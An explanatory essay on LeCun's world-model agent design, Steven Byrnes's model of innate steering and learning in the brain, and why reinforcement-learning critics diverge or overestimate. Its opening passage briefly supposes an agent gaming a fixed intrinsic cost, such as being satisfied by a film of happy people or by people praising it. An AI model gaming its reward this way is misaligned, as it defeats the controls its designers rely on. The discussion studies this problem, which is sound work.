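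One reply is that Byrnes's classifier takes pixels as input, whereas LeCun's intrinsic cost takes the state that perception and the world model produce. A good world model would represent a film of happy people differently from happy people in the room. Byrnes had considered this reading but left it out because he wasn't sure what LeCun intended. The reply weakens the film example more than the heroin example, in which real people are praising the AI.

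It also creates a new difficulty, because the world model's internal state changes as the model learns. Suppose the state has two numbers, z₁ for how much pain a nearby person is in and z₂ for how bright the room is, and the intrinsic cost is 5z₁. After further training, the model might store brightness in z₁ and pain in z₂. Its predictions could remain as accurate, but the frozen formula would now penalise bright rooms and ignore pain. Real changes would be less tidy but could have the same effect.

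Engineers could freeze the perception and world-model modules as well, but then the agent would learn no new concepts. They could retrain the cost whenever the model changes, but then the cost would no longer be immutable. Or they could keep an old copy of the perception module just for the cost, which would then score new situations using outdated concepts, much like the original classifier.

### Planners with joint-embedding world models

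Most of the progress since 2022 has been on the world model, which LeCun proposes building as a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor estimates the representation that will follow an action, without generating the future image. The encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving all images the same representation, much as Samuel's checkers program could have given every position the same score. Developers prevent this during training, for example by penalizing representations that vary too little.

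These world models can already control robots. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2, after training on a modest amount of robot data, can plan how to handle objects without further training on the task. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), it plans each action in about 16 seconds, while a planner that generates images takes about four minutes.

The usual planner is given an image of the goal rather than drives of its own. It searches for actions whose predicted result has a representation close to the goal's. The distance between the two representations serves as the cost, but it depends on a learned encoder, so it is not a fixed cost in LeCun's sense. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) points out that the model is trained to predict the near future, whereas a planner needs to rank possible futures by progress towards the goal. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World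 Models* (2026) argues that accurate predictions do not guarantee that distance ranks plans correctly. For example, two points on opposite sides of a wall may have similar representations even if the only door is far away.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, addressed this by training the distance to act as a learned value. LeCun is one of the co-authors. They gave the agent a fixed cost of 1 for every step on which it was not at the goal, so the best route was the shortest one. If E is the encoder and g is the goal, the value is minus the distance between the two representations:

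V(s, g) = −‖E(s) − E(g)‖

Away from the goal, the TD error is then

δ = −1 + γ V(s′, g) − V(s, g)

They trained the encoder to reduce this error on recorded random movements, and gave positive errors much more weight than negative ones. The same kind of asymmetry made some of the simulated dopamine critics optimistic. It helps here because most random routes are long, and the value should reflect the best route in the data, not the average one. But where outcomes depend on chance, the method is biased towards treating good luck as something the agent can repeat.

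The table shows the proportion of plans that succeeded. In the wall task, the agent had to go through a door to reach the other side. With the one-way distance, the journey from A to B can be longer than the journey back.

| Training of the encoder | Wall, short steps | Wall, long steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only (standard JEPA) | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Value, ordinary distance | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
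| Value, one-way distance | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Value with one-way distance, plus prediction | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

The best learned value clearly helped in the wall task with short steps. Destrade and colleagues tested only 80 mazes, so the gain in the mazes amounts to about seven more successes and could be due to chance. Training the encoder for value and prediction together worked worse than training it for value and then adding the predictor.

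Destrade and colleagues think the learned values are least accurate far from the goal, partly because discounting makes distant states hard to tell apart. With γ at 0.9, the values of states one and two steps from the goal differ by 0.9, but those of states 30 and 31 steps away differ by only about 0.04, so a small error in the encoder could reverse their order. They suggest a hierarchy of representations, with higher levels covering longer distances.

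A good learned value function would be useful because long plans are unreliable. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on planning error that grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The actual error may be smaller, but the result supports LeCun's idea that a critic should replace part of the world model's work. Not all recent planners include a critic, however. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026), for example, adds a second term to the goal distance but fits no value function.

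### Which parts are still missing

The first open question LeCun listed in 2022 was whether anyone could build a hierarchical JEPA and train it from video. *H-JEPA* (2026), by Wancong Zhang, LeCun and others, presents hierarchical world models that plan from images, with the upper levels choosing subgoals for the lower ones. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a three-level version on 50 tasks in which a simulated ant had to cross a maze. It solved 72% of the tasks on average, and 92% in at least one of three runs. Liu and colleagues improved its planning by adding a learned generator that proposes actions. The "critic" in their title is the frozen world model with its goal distance, not a learned value function.

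Other researchers have built something like LeCun's fast policy. *LeWAM* (2026) trains a policy together with the world model, and the policy can either act directly or generate plans for the world model to evaluate.

LeCun wanted the world model to represent several possible futures, but *VJEPA* (2026) describes existing JEPA world models as deterministic, meaning they predict only one. It proposes a version that predicts probabilities. According to *From Generation to Simulation*, this version has been tested only in theory and in toy experiments.

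The parts of LeCun's proposal that matter most to his dispute with Byrnes have not been built. These planners pursue a goal they are given. They do not combine built-in drives and guardrails with a critic that learns from remembered intrinsic costs, and they have no configurator to weigh one drive against another. LeCun called the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal and left open how it could learn to divide a task into subgoals. The planners' results therefore provide little evidence about whether a fixed intrinsic cost would keep an agent under control.

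LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to develop world models. The company says it wants to build "controllable and safe" systems, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, but LeCun has not given a definite date for its first world model. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the project starts with fundamental research and will not lead to a product quickly.

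## How does Byrnes's model of the brain divide innate steering from learning?

A fixed cost function that takes its input from a learned world model can go wrong when the model changes. Animals have a harder version of this problem, because their genes must specify innate drives before the animal has learned a world model. Steven Byrnes's model of the brain is largely an account of how evolution could have solved this problem. He first published his account in 2022 in a series of posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and released a substantial revision in January 2026. The series is about how people could safely use a future AI that learns as the brain does, but six of its fifteen posts are about neuroscience.

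### The two subsystems

In the third post, *Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part "learns from scratch". The early output of a part that does so helps the animal no more often than chance would, and the part becomes useful only through learning during the animal's life. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem and thinks they make up over 90% of the human brain by volume. They include the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum.

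The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains innate reactions, such as getting goosebumps when cold, and sends the signals that train the Learning Subsystem. The fixed reward function is therefore in the Steering Subsystem, while the critic, actor and world model are in the Learning Subsystem.

Genes can still specify the learning rules, large-scale wiring and learning rates of a system that learns from scratch. In the second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no recipe for producing one. The bird learns to sing by trial and error, with its brainstem evaluating each attempt. Most people would call the song innate, although the bird had to learn it.

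Experience also changes a few settings in the Steering Subsystem. Mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive because of a change in the hypothalamus, and rats that repeatedly run dangerously short of salt develop a stronger appetite for it. Byrnes distinguishes these changes from learning from scratch because each adjusts only one or a few numbers in an innate circuit, whereas the cortex may adjust billions. The reward function in his model therefore has a fixed form but some adjustable settings.

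### Why innate circuits cannot read learned concepts

A mouse runs from a dark shape that expands in the upper part of its view, since the shape may be a diving bird. A simple innate detector in the brainstem triggers this reaction. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have built the reaction on the visual cortex, which learns patterns from whatever the animal sees. Some neurons there may come to respond to expanding dark shapes, but the genes cannot specify in advance which ones, so they cannot wire those neurons to the circuit for running away.

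In Byrnes's model, the brain needs both of its sets of sensory circuits, which the neuroscientist David Linden has cited as an example of clumsy design. Innate detectors can trigger innate reactions, and the cortex can learn things evolution could never have anticipated, such as the smell of one particular tree.

Innate circuits can detect birds, pain and sweetness, but not debt, exam grades or soy sauce. Yet people have strong feelings about debt, so these circuits must somehow get information about what a person is thinking.

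### From a thought to a verdict

Suppose a hungry person thinks, "I'm going to eat that candy." Byrnes uses "thought" broadly for whatever the cortex is doing at that moment, including what the person sees, remembers and plans. He calls the part that produces thoughts the Thought Generator, which combines the actor with the world model. The person has some choice about what to think, but the senses and the world model limit that choice. Someone looking at an empty desk can imagine a cat on it but cannot decide to see one.

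Small predictors called Thought Assessors then respond to the thought. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, and each predicts a different signal from the Steering Subsystem. One predicts salivation, another goosebumps, and another the release of the stress hormone cortisol. Another, the critic, predicts how good or bad the thought will turn out to be overall. Byrnes calls this overall goodness "valence" and the critic's output the "valence guess".

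Byrnes calls these predictions, taken together, a scorecard. Genes fix its categories, which include goosebumps but not debt, and experience determines how each thought scores. Because each entry has its own innate wiring, a hardwired circuit can react to a prediction that a sweet taste is coming soon without representing candy.

The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about hunger, pain and taste. It may release hormones or start the person salivating, and it also sets the thought's actual valence. If the valence is strongly positive, the thought persists, prompts further thoughts and can move the muscles. If it is strongly negative, the thought disappears and the cortex produces another.

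The cycle also trains the learned parts. The assessors correct their predictions using the signals that the Steering Subsystem actually produces, and good verdicts make the Thought Generator more likely to produce similar thoughts. Errors in predicting sensory input train the world model.

Choosing between plans often takes several cycles. Byrnes imagines a fish swimming left towards its cave when it sees a path to the reef on the right. For a fraction of a second, it thinks of going there. If that thought gets a worse verdict than the thought of the cave did, the first thought returns and the fish swims on. He cites recordings by Johnson and Redish (2007) that suggest rats at a fork in a maze imagine the two routes in turn.

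### Accepting the guess or overriding it

Most thoughts concern things that have not happened yet, so the Steering Subsystem often has no independent evidence about whether they are good. Byrnes proposes that it then uses the critic's guess as its evaluation. When innate circuits do have evidence, they override the guess with their own evaluation.

Byrnes gives the example of someone who feels cold and thinks of fetching a cosy sweater from upstairs. Nothing rewarding happens during the thirty-second walk, but the person keeps going because the valence guess is positive and the Steering Subsystem uses it. When the person puts on the sweater, innate circuits detect the warmth and softness and override the guess with a positive ground-truth signal, which corrects the critic.

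The other assessors work the same way, and one can be in override mode while another is not. For example, the body digests food faster if it starts making enzymes before a meal, so it makes them whenever the relevant assessor predicts they will be needed. If food arrives when there are too few enzymes, an innate circuit increases production. If the body has been making enzymes for a long time and no food has come, the circuit stops production.

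Let P(s) be an assessor's prediction in situation s, s′ the situation a moment later, and R the signal that an innate circuit supplies when it overrides. The errors that train the assessor are

Accepting the guess: δ = P(s′) − P(s)

Overriding it: δ = R − P(s)

The first is a TD error with no reward and no discounting, so the assessor bootstraps. It learns to predict the next override as early as its information allows. Without any overrides, it could settle on a constant output, as Samuel's checkers program could have.

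One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that a repeating wave could go uncorrected, just as a constant output would. If the assessor predicts 0.3 seconds ahead, a wave that repeats every 0.3 seconds would match itself perfectly. Byrnes agreed that the error would be zero, but doubted that a slow learner with unchanging input would produce such a wave. He has worked through the circuit only in his head and has not simulated it.

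A second difficulty is that a simple TD learner would learn too slowly. At 0.3 seconds per time step, the walk upstairs takes 100 time steps. In the corridor example, value spread back by one place on each pass, so the bottom of the stairs would not gain any value until the hundredth trip. Byrnes answers that the idea of fetching the sweater stays active throughout the walk. If the critic relies only on that idea, the sweater gives an override of 1, and the learning rate is 0.5, then the critic's guess at both the bottom and the top of the stairs is 0.5 after one trip and 0.75 after two.

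This fits the finding by Jeong and colleagues that the dopamine response to a tone grew in place instead of moving back in time from the sucrose. But the shortcut works only if the world model already contains a suitable idea, so part of the problem is explaining how the brain learns such ideas.

In June 2026, Byrnes proposed another refinement, in which the learning rate briefly drops to zero when something unrelated grabs a person's attention. For example, someone doing maths homework might be considering taking the square root of both sides of an equation when an alarm reminds them of an appointment. The ordinary rule would adjust the value of taking the square root towards the value of the appointment, although the two are unrelated.

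The innate circuits can also override the critic based on what the other assessors predict. In Byrnes's explanation of the salt-deficient rats, the critic predicted something bad, but another assessor predicted a salty taste, so the innate circuits overrode the critic.

Byrnes also applies the model to a story told by the psychotherapist David Burns, who as a schoolboy stood terrified at the top of a ladder for about a quarter of an hour until his fear of heights suddenly vanished. In his interpretation, nothing changed on the ladder, so the fear predictor kept producing the same output until an innate circuit shut the reaction down, and this override retrained the predictor. In a 2024 version of the fifth post, *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes admits that this feels like "speculation piled on top of speculation". The story is also a single anecdote, and other theories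 of how fear fades could explain it.

### The next override or the sum of rewards?

In Byrnes's model, value is the expected size of the next override, whenever that comes, rather than the usual expected sum of future rewards. He calls this rule "switch" and the usual one "summation". The table compares them without discounting, using invented numbers.

| What happens | Sum | Switch |
|---|---|---|
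| Pain of −1 a second for 20 seconds | −20 | −1 |
| Pain of −1 a second for 40 seconds | −40 | −1 |
| A won game of Go, with 1 at the end and nothing before | 1 | 1 |
| A jelly bean worth 1, then a monster attack worth −100 tomorrow | −99 | 1 |

Byrnes prefers the switch because of cases like the first two. When he stubs his toe, it sometimes hurts for 20 seconds and sometimes for 40, but he does not think of the longer pain as twice as bad. Five minutes later, he could not say which was which. Psychologists have similarly found that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end (the peak-end rule).

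This is fairly weak evidence, because it concerns how people remember pain, whereas a value function predicts future pain. Most people who had to choose in advance would surely take 20 seconds of pain over 40.

The switch can support long-term planning if the thought being judged includes the important consequences. The last row of the table seems to be a serious problem for the switch, since an animal that predicted only the next override would eat the jelly bean. Byrnes replies that he would refuse it because he would be thinking about tomorrow, so the thought being judged would be "eat this and lose an arm", which gets a bad verdict immediately. The sum can account for consequences that the animal is not thinking about, if it has learned about them from experience.

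The switch also changes the meaning of reward, which the 2024 version of the post defines as the ground truth for what the value function should be at this moment. This reward reflects the animal's prospects as well as its present circumstances, so adding it to the value of the next situation would count those prospects twice. The switch avoids this because the override replaces the critic's prediction instead of adding to it.

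Evidence that animals add up several separate rewards would count against the switch. One test would be to teach an animal that one cue brings a single drop of juice and another brings three drops a few seconds apart. If the animal adds up the rewards, the second cue should have up to three times the value of the first, but if it uses a pure switch, the two values should be equal. The multi-step task for monkeys already seems to be evidence against the switch, because dopamine responses there fitted a discounted sum that peaked in the middle, and the expected size of the next override should not have peaked there.

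However, such results may not settle the question, because each rule can produce the same training target as the other if reward can depend on value. Without discounting, the sum rule trains the critic towards r + V(s′). If the reward is r = R − V(s′), the target becomes R, as under the switch. An experimenter could tell the rules apart only by knowing how the brain computes its reward. Byrnes thinks the truth is only closer to the switch than to the sum, and that the choice matters little for the rest of his model.

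### Rewards that depend on thoughts

In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, reward depends on the agent's situation and actions. In Byrnes's model, it also depends on what the animal is thinking. A person lying in bed can remember something funny, laugh and enjoy it, although nothing in the room has changed. The same round of golf can be pleasant or unpleasant depending on how the player thinks about it.

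Fear of spiders is an example of how a thought could acquire this power. When someone sees a large spider, innate circuits make their heart race and draw their attention to it. The racing heart is a ground-truth signal for the assessor that predicts physical arousal. Because the person is now thinking about the spider, the assessor learns to connect arousal with the concept of a spider. Later, just thinking that there might be a spider in the bed can make them nervous. The innate fear has become attached to a learned concept, although the genes could not have specified which neurons would represent that concept.

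Byrnes discusses an objection to this account in the comments on his post *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Someone who sees a spider drop onto an exercise bike in a dark basement is also thinking about the bike, so they should become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes mostly accepts this, but thinks the fear would usually be too weak to notice. If the bike, the basement and the dim light each added 0.1 to the predicted arousal, returning to the same spot would give 0.3, while a different bike in a bright gym would give only 0.1. Several frights involving different bikes would strengthen the link between bikes and fear, and harmless encounters would weaken it.

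### Social motives

Byrnes thinks human social motives need rewards of this kind. In the thirteenth post, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he argues that the near-universal wish to be liked or admired must come from innate circuitry. But no sense organ detects admiration. It may reach a person as a nod, a letter or a remark that someone else passes on, and only the learned world model can recognise what these have in common. (He has a separate argument against giving AI systems rewards based only on their behaviour.)

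In Byrnes's account, one person's smile could affect another's innate circuits through associations the observer learned from their own feelings. The world model forms a concept of pleasure from how the observer's body feels at pleasant moments, and it learns that pleasure goes with smiling. While the observer is attending to their own feelings, the pleasure assessor learns to connect this concept with the innate pleasure signal. When the observer later sees a friend smile, the smile brings the concept to mind, and the concept weakly activates the assessor. This gives the innate circuits a faint signal that reflects the friend's feelings.

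This link should not last under an ordinary learning rule. Each time the friend smiled and the observer felt nothing special, the error would weaken the link until the smile had no effect. Byrnes therefore proposes that the pleasure assessor learns only while people are attending to their own feelings. The whole account depends on this timing, and his explanation in the comments cites no experiment that tests it.

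A commenter argued that the thought "she is happy" is too different from the feeling of happiness to activate the same predictor, and suggested that people have innate detectors for facial expressions instead. Byrnes replies that the two thoughts need only overlap, as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" do. He adds that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, which would be surprising if those intuitions depended mainly on seeing faces.

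The same commenter asked why people do not convince themselves that their friends are happy and enjoy the reward. Byrnes answers that the world model learns by predicting sensory input, so people cannot choose their beliefs for the pleasure they bring. They can still influence their beliefs indirectly, including through motivated reasoning, and they can avoid unhappy friends. He sees burnout among people who work with trauma victims as a related case. He says he cannot fully defend part of his answer because it involves details of brain algorithms that he does not want to discuss publicly.

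Byrnes's announcement of the January 2026 revision, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, gives broader reasons for tracing even friendship and justice to innate drives. If the game-playing program MuZero always received zero reward, it would act at random forever and never start to fight for justice. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, as they have for aggression.

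The MuZero argument shows that an agent needs some reward, not that it needs a special one for kindness. A child might learn to value other people because they bring food and comfort. Byrnes replies that such kindness is only a means to an end. He points to intelligent people with psychopathic traits, who can answer questions about ethics correctly but do not care about the answers. The rodent findings are more direct evidence, though they do not show how a concept as abstract as justice could connect to such cells.

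### What is established and what is conjecture

Some of the model's components have good support in neuroscience. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many innate circuits, some senses have separate innate and learned pathways, and dopamine can act as a teaching signal. Fruit flies have a similar arrangement for smell, with one pathway to a region that learns and another to a region for innate responses. The earlier finding of brainstem activity related to reward predictions is consistent with Byrnes's model, since the Steering Subsystem receives learned predictions even though it does not learn them.

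The evidence for many separate loops between assessors and innate circuits is only suggestive. Byrnes cites work by Lischinsky and colleagues (2023) on two small groups of amygdala neurons that already differ in the embryo and, in adults, respond in different circumstances and connect to different targets. Verharen and colleagues (2020) describe dopamine neurons that fire in response to unpleasant events, which is the kind of training signal a predictor of freezing or cortisol would need. Byrnes says he has no very solid evidence either way. He has also redrawn the anatomy several times since 2022 and deleted a long discussion of it, much of which he now considers wrong. The switch, the changes in learning rate and the account of empathy are his own conjectures.

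In 2016, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested a related idea, which he recalls in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. Evolution, he proposed, had built many specialised cost functions, which might train different parts of the cortex to learn what an animal needs for its way of life. In Byrnes's model, the training signals go mainly to the striatum and amygdala, though Byrnes also thinks that different areas of the cortex have different training targets. Marblestone praises Byrnes's account as a remarkable synthesis of the literature, but this praise is not a test of the account.

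One objection is that the model revives the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which mammals evolved a new cortex on top of an old reptilian brain. Byrnes admits the resemblance but rejects the theory's evolutionary account. The earliest vertebrates already had a simple forerunner of the cortex half a billion years ago, and he thinks innate circuits were steering it even then.

Researchers disagree more seriously about whether the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that the mind has evolved specialised innate modules. Other researchers compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network. In their view, the cortex starts life with useful settings and then adjusts them.

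Newborns ought to provide the best test of Byrnes's model. Blumberg and Adolph (2023) argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. This supports Byrnes, but evidence from newborns is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns really copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, since newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Babies may also have begun learning in the womb, so a skill present at birth need not be innate.

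Byrnes also argues that if roughly the same circuitry handles vision, language and planning in different areas of the cortex, then those areas probably learned their different jobs from different inputs. But similar circuitry doesn't rule out useful initial settings, since two artificial networks can have identical wiring even if one starts from random weights and the other from pretrained ones.

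In a comment on the fourth post, *The “short-term predictor”*, Byrnes considers a predictor that starts with an innate flinch and improves with experience. Fruit flies may have something like it, since some of their output neurons receive extra signals that seem to bypass the randomly wired part of the circuit. He thinks nearly everything important in the series would still hold if predictors were partly hardwired like this. Innate settings in the cortex could matter more, because if some cortical neurons represented the same thing in every animal, genes could connect drives to them directly, and those drives would not need a scorecard.

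## Why do critics learn wrong values even in familiar situations?

In the corridor, the reward from the food always corrected the critic's mistakes eventually, because the critic stored a separate value for each place and the dog kept walking to the bowl. A critic built from a neural network has no such guarantee and can be badly wrong even about situations the agent meets every day. Its estimates may grow without limit or settle too high, or the network may lose its ability to learn.

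### How estimates can grow without limit

Most critics calculate the values of all situations from a shared set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than looking them up in a table. With this method, called function approximation, correcting the value of one situation also changes the values of others.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the danger with a small example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. The critic has a single weight, w, and gives the first situation a value of w and the second a value of 2w. The first situation always leads to the second, and there is no reward, so both true values are 0 and the correct weight is 0.

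Suppose w starts at 1, the discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent only ever updates the first situation. The two values are 1 and 2, so the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and w rises to 1.08. The update should have brought the first value closer to its target of 1.8. But the second value has risen too, to 2.16, which moves the target up to 1.944. The error is now 0.864, larger than before. Each update changes w by

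α (2γ − 1) w

If γ is above 0.5, each update pushes w away from 0. Here w grows by 8% per update, reaching about 2.2 after ten and 2,200 after a hundred.

The runaway growth needs three ingredients, and removing any one of them stops it here:

| Change to the example | What happens |
|---|---|
| The critic stores a separate value for each situation | The first value rises to 1.8 and stops |
| The critic learns from the actual return of 0, without bootstrapping | w shrinks by 10% per update |
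| The critic updates each situation as often as the agent visits it | w shrinks towards 0 |

The last row depends on what happens in the second situation. In the original example, the agent usually stays there for a while. If the chance of leaving is 5% on each step, it stays for 20 steps on average, and the average error on each step is 0.9 × 0.95 × 2w − 2w = −0.29w. Because w is multiplied by 2 there, each update lowers it by 0.1 × 2 × 0.29w, or about 6%. Twenty such updates more than cancel the one 8% rise, and a typical visit cuts w to about a third of its earlier value.

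Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from data that a different policy produced. It lets an agent reuse old experience and learn about the best policy while it explores. But the critic may update some situations too rarely to undo accidental changes to their values. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the problem to bootstrapping methods, which usually do not minimise any fixed measure of error, because the target changes with the estimate.

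### Baird's counterexample

Leemon Baird had already shown in 1995 that a critic can learn wrong values, as in the example above, even when it has enough weights to represent the correct ones. His critic has eight weights for only seven situations, and setting every weight to 0 would make all its values correct.

The critic assigns six "upper" situations values of 2w₁ + w₈, 2w₂ + w₈ and so on up to 2w₆ + w₈, and assigns the "lower" situation a value of w₇ + 2w₈. Every reward is 0. The critic is evaluating a policy that always moves to the lower situation and stays there, but the data come from a policy that visits all seven situations equally often.

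Suppose every weight starts at 1 except w₇, which starts at 10, and γ is 0.99. The upper values are then 3 and the lower value is 12. Each of the six upper situations has an error of 0.99 × 12 − 3 = 8.88, so together they contribute 53.28 to the update of the shared weight w₈. The lower situation has an error of 0.99 × 12 − 12 = −0.12, which contributes −0.24 because w₈ counts double there. With a learning rate of 0.01, one round of updates raises w₈ from 1 to 1.53 and the lower value from 12 to about 13.1, further from its true value. Later updates move the upper values toward this higher target, and the weights eventually grow without limit.

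If the agent followed the policy it was evaluating, it would spend nearly all its time in the lower situation, and the small downward pulls would outweigh the upward ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Baird's values are simple weighted sums, so values can diverge even without a neural network. Newer algorithms converge on his example, but van Hasselt and colleagues observed in 2018 that most such methods did not extend to neural networks and that few people used them in practice.

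### How often deep networks diverge

The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind introduced in 2013, has all three ingredients. It uses a neural network, bootstraps, and learns from a replay buffer, which stores experience from earlier versions of its policy. Yet it learned to play many Atari video games.

To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude. They called it "soft divergence" when an estimate exceeded this limit.

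The estimates did not grow without limit in any run, but soft divergence was common. In many runs, the estimates rose past a million and later fell back below 100. The table gives the proportion of affected runs for ordinary Q-learning, averaged over the other settings.

| Q-learning runs | Soft divergence |
|---|---|
| All | 61% |
| Bootstrapping after 1 step | 94% |
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps | 21% |
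| Small networks | 53% |
| Larger networks | 67% |
| Replaying all experience equally often | 52% |
| Strongly favouring experience with large errors | 77% |

Waiting longer before bootstrapping helped, and replaying a more distorted sample of experience hurt, as the theory predicts. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable because they can keep situations more separate, but the larger networks were less stable, even though they played better.

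It also helped to use a target network, a frozen copy of the critic that supplies the bootstrapped predictions and that the agent replaces only occasionally. In the two-situation example, a copy frozen at w = 1 sets a target of 1.8. Once the critic reaches that target, the next copy sets a target of 3.24, and so on, so the target network slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. In the Atari tests, combining a target network with double Q-learning, a method for reducing overestimation, cut soft divergence to about 10%.

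A similar recovery from enormous values occurs in the small example if the critic can also learn a second number, which it adds to both features. In that case, w first seems to diverge and then returns to 0. A neural network also learns its own features, which may explain why it can recover.

Soft divergence still hurts performance. Runs with impossible values tended to score worse, although some with values around 1,000 played well, presumably because the actions were still ranked in roughly the right order. The training runs were fairly short.

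In actor-critic agents, the actor can make the critic's errors worse. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, trained a critic for a simulated hopping robot. The critic's estimates settled when the policy was fixed, even without a slowly changing target network, but when the actor was learning from the critic at the same time, they diverged unless the target network changed slowly. An actor that learns from inaccurate estimates chooses worse actions, and the resulting data and targets can make the estimates even less accurate.

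*Stop Regressing* (2024) takes another approach and trains critics by classification. The network outputs a probability for each of several bins covering the range of possible values, rather than a single number. If bins centred on 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1. This improved performance in several kinds of task and made large networks easier to use, mainly because the critic handled noisy and changing targets better. An Atari critic with a top bin at 100 could not produce an estimate of a million, but it could still rank actions wrongly.

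These remedies have made divergence manageable in many tasks, but they don't guarantee that it won't occur. *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes the deadly triad as a risk, and adds that learning can diverge even when the data come from the agent's current policy.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

An estimate can also be wrong without running away. In Q-learning, the critic's target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

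r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of taking action a′ in the next situation, and "max" selects the highest estimate. Suppose there are ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54 because "max" selects the action with the highest error. The average is 0.56 with two actions and about 2.5 with a hundred.

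Bootstrapping passes this overestimate back to earlier situations. With γ at 0.9, the target for the previous situation is too high by 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.4. If every situation had ten such actions and the errors never averaged out, the bias b would settle at about 13.9, the solution to b = 0.9 (b + 1.54). In a table, the errors would shrink with experience, but a neural network always keeps some error because it has to fit many situations with the same weights.

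Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning in 2010 to remove this bias. The agent learns two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, from different experience. To update Q₁, it uses Q₁ to choose the best next action but Q₂ to evaluate it:

r + γ Q₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁

When Q₁ overestimates an action's value by chance, Q₂ is no more likely to overestimate that action than any other. In the example with ten actions, this reduces the average error from 1.54 to 0.

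The method can also make estimates too low. Suppose one action is worth 1, another is worth 0, and the errors are as before. The higher of two single estimates averages 1.20, which is 0.20 too high. With double estimates, Q₁ chooses the better action only 76% of the time, so the average is 0.76, which is 0.24 too low.

### From double Q-learning to deep networks

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) applied double Q-learning to DQN. The resulting method, Double DQN, avoids training a second network by using the target network to evaluate the actions that the main network chooses. It reduced overestimation in Atari games and found better policies. But the target network is an older copy of the main one, so their errors tend to be the same.

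A decade later, *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) measured how much overestimation remained. It compared the critic's predictions with the returns the agent then collected, in 57 Atari games with five runs each. Double DQN overestimated in every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Their own method trains two critics that share most of a network but have separate outputs. Each critic learns from targets that the other evaluates, and from a separate sample of the stored experience. The method overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and scored better in 47. Its average score over the middle half of the results was 31% higher.

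Reducing bias did not always improve play. With two separate networks, the critics often underestimated values, and the gain over Double DQN fell to 23%. In tests on 11 of the games, giving each critic its own store of experience reduced overestimation further, but made the shared network play slightly worse and the separate networks much worse. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that measures to keep two critics independent can also make each one harder to train. Their method works only when the agent chooses from a list of separate actions, and they had not yet tested it alongside several other standard improvements to DQN.

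### Twin critics and pessimism

Robots usually choose from a continuous range of movements, so they cannot compare every action. Instead, an actor learns to produce actions that the critic rates highly, which has much the same effect as taking a maximum. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, under basic assumptions, this makes the critic overestimate values. They confirmed it in two simulated robots by comparing the critic's estimates with actual returns over 1,000 trials. The Double DQN approach barely helped, because the actor changed so slowly that the current and target networks were nearly identical.

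Their method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target for both:

r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

If both critics are right on average, with the same independent errors as before, this lower estimate averages −0.56. The method is deliberately pessimistic. Fujimoto and colleagues consider pessimism much safer than optimism because an actor tends to choose overrated actions, which spreads their errors, and to avoid underrated ones.

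TD3 also updates the actor less often and adds a little noise to the actions in its targets. The table shows the separate effect of the twin critics, both when they are added to a tuned basic method and when they are removed from TD3. The scores are average returns over ten runs.

| Simulated robot | Basic method | Basic method with twin critics | TD3 without twin critics | Full TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
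| Ant | 564 | 3,819 | 850 | 4,185 |
| Walker | 2,362 | 3,979 | 2,579 | 4,565 |
| Hopper | 1,062 | 1,134 | 1,837 | 3,305 |
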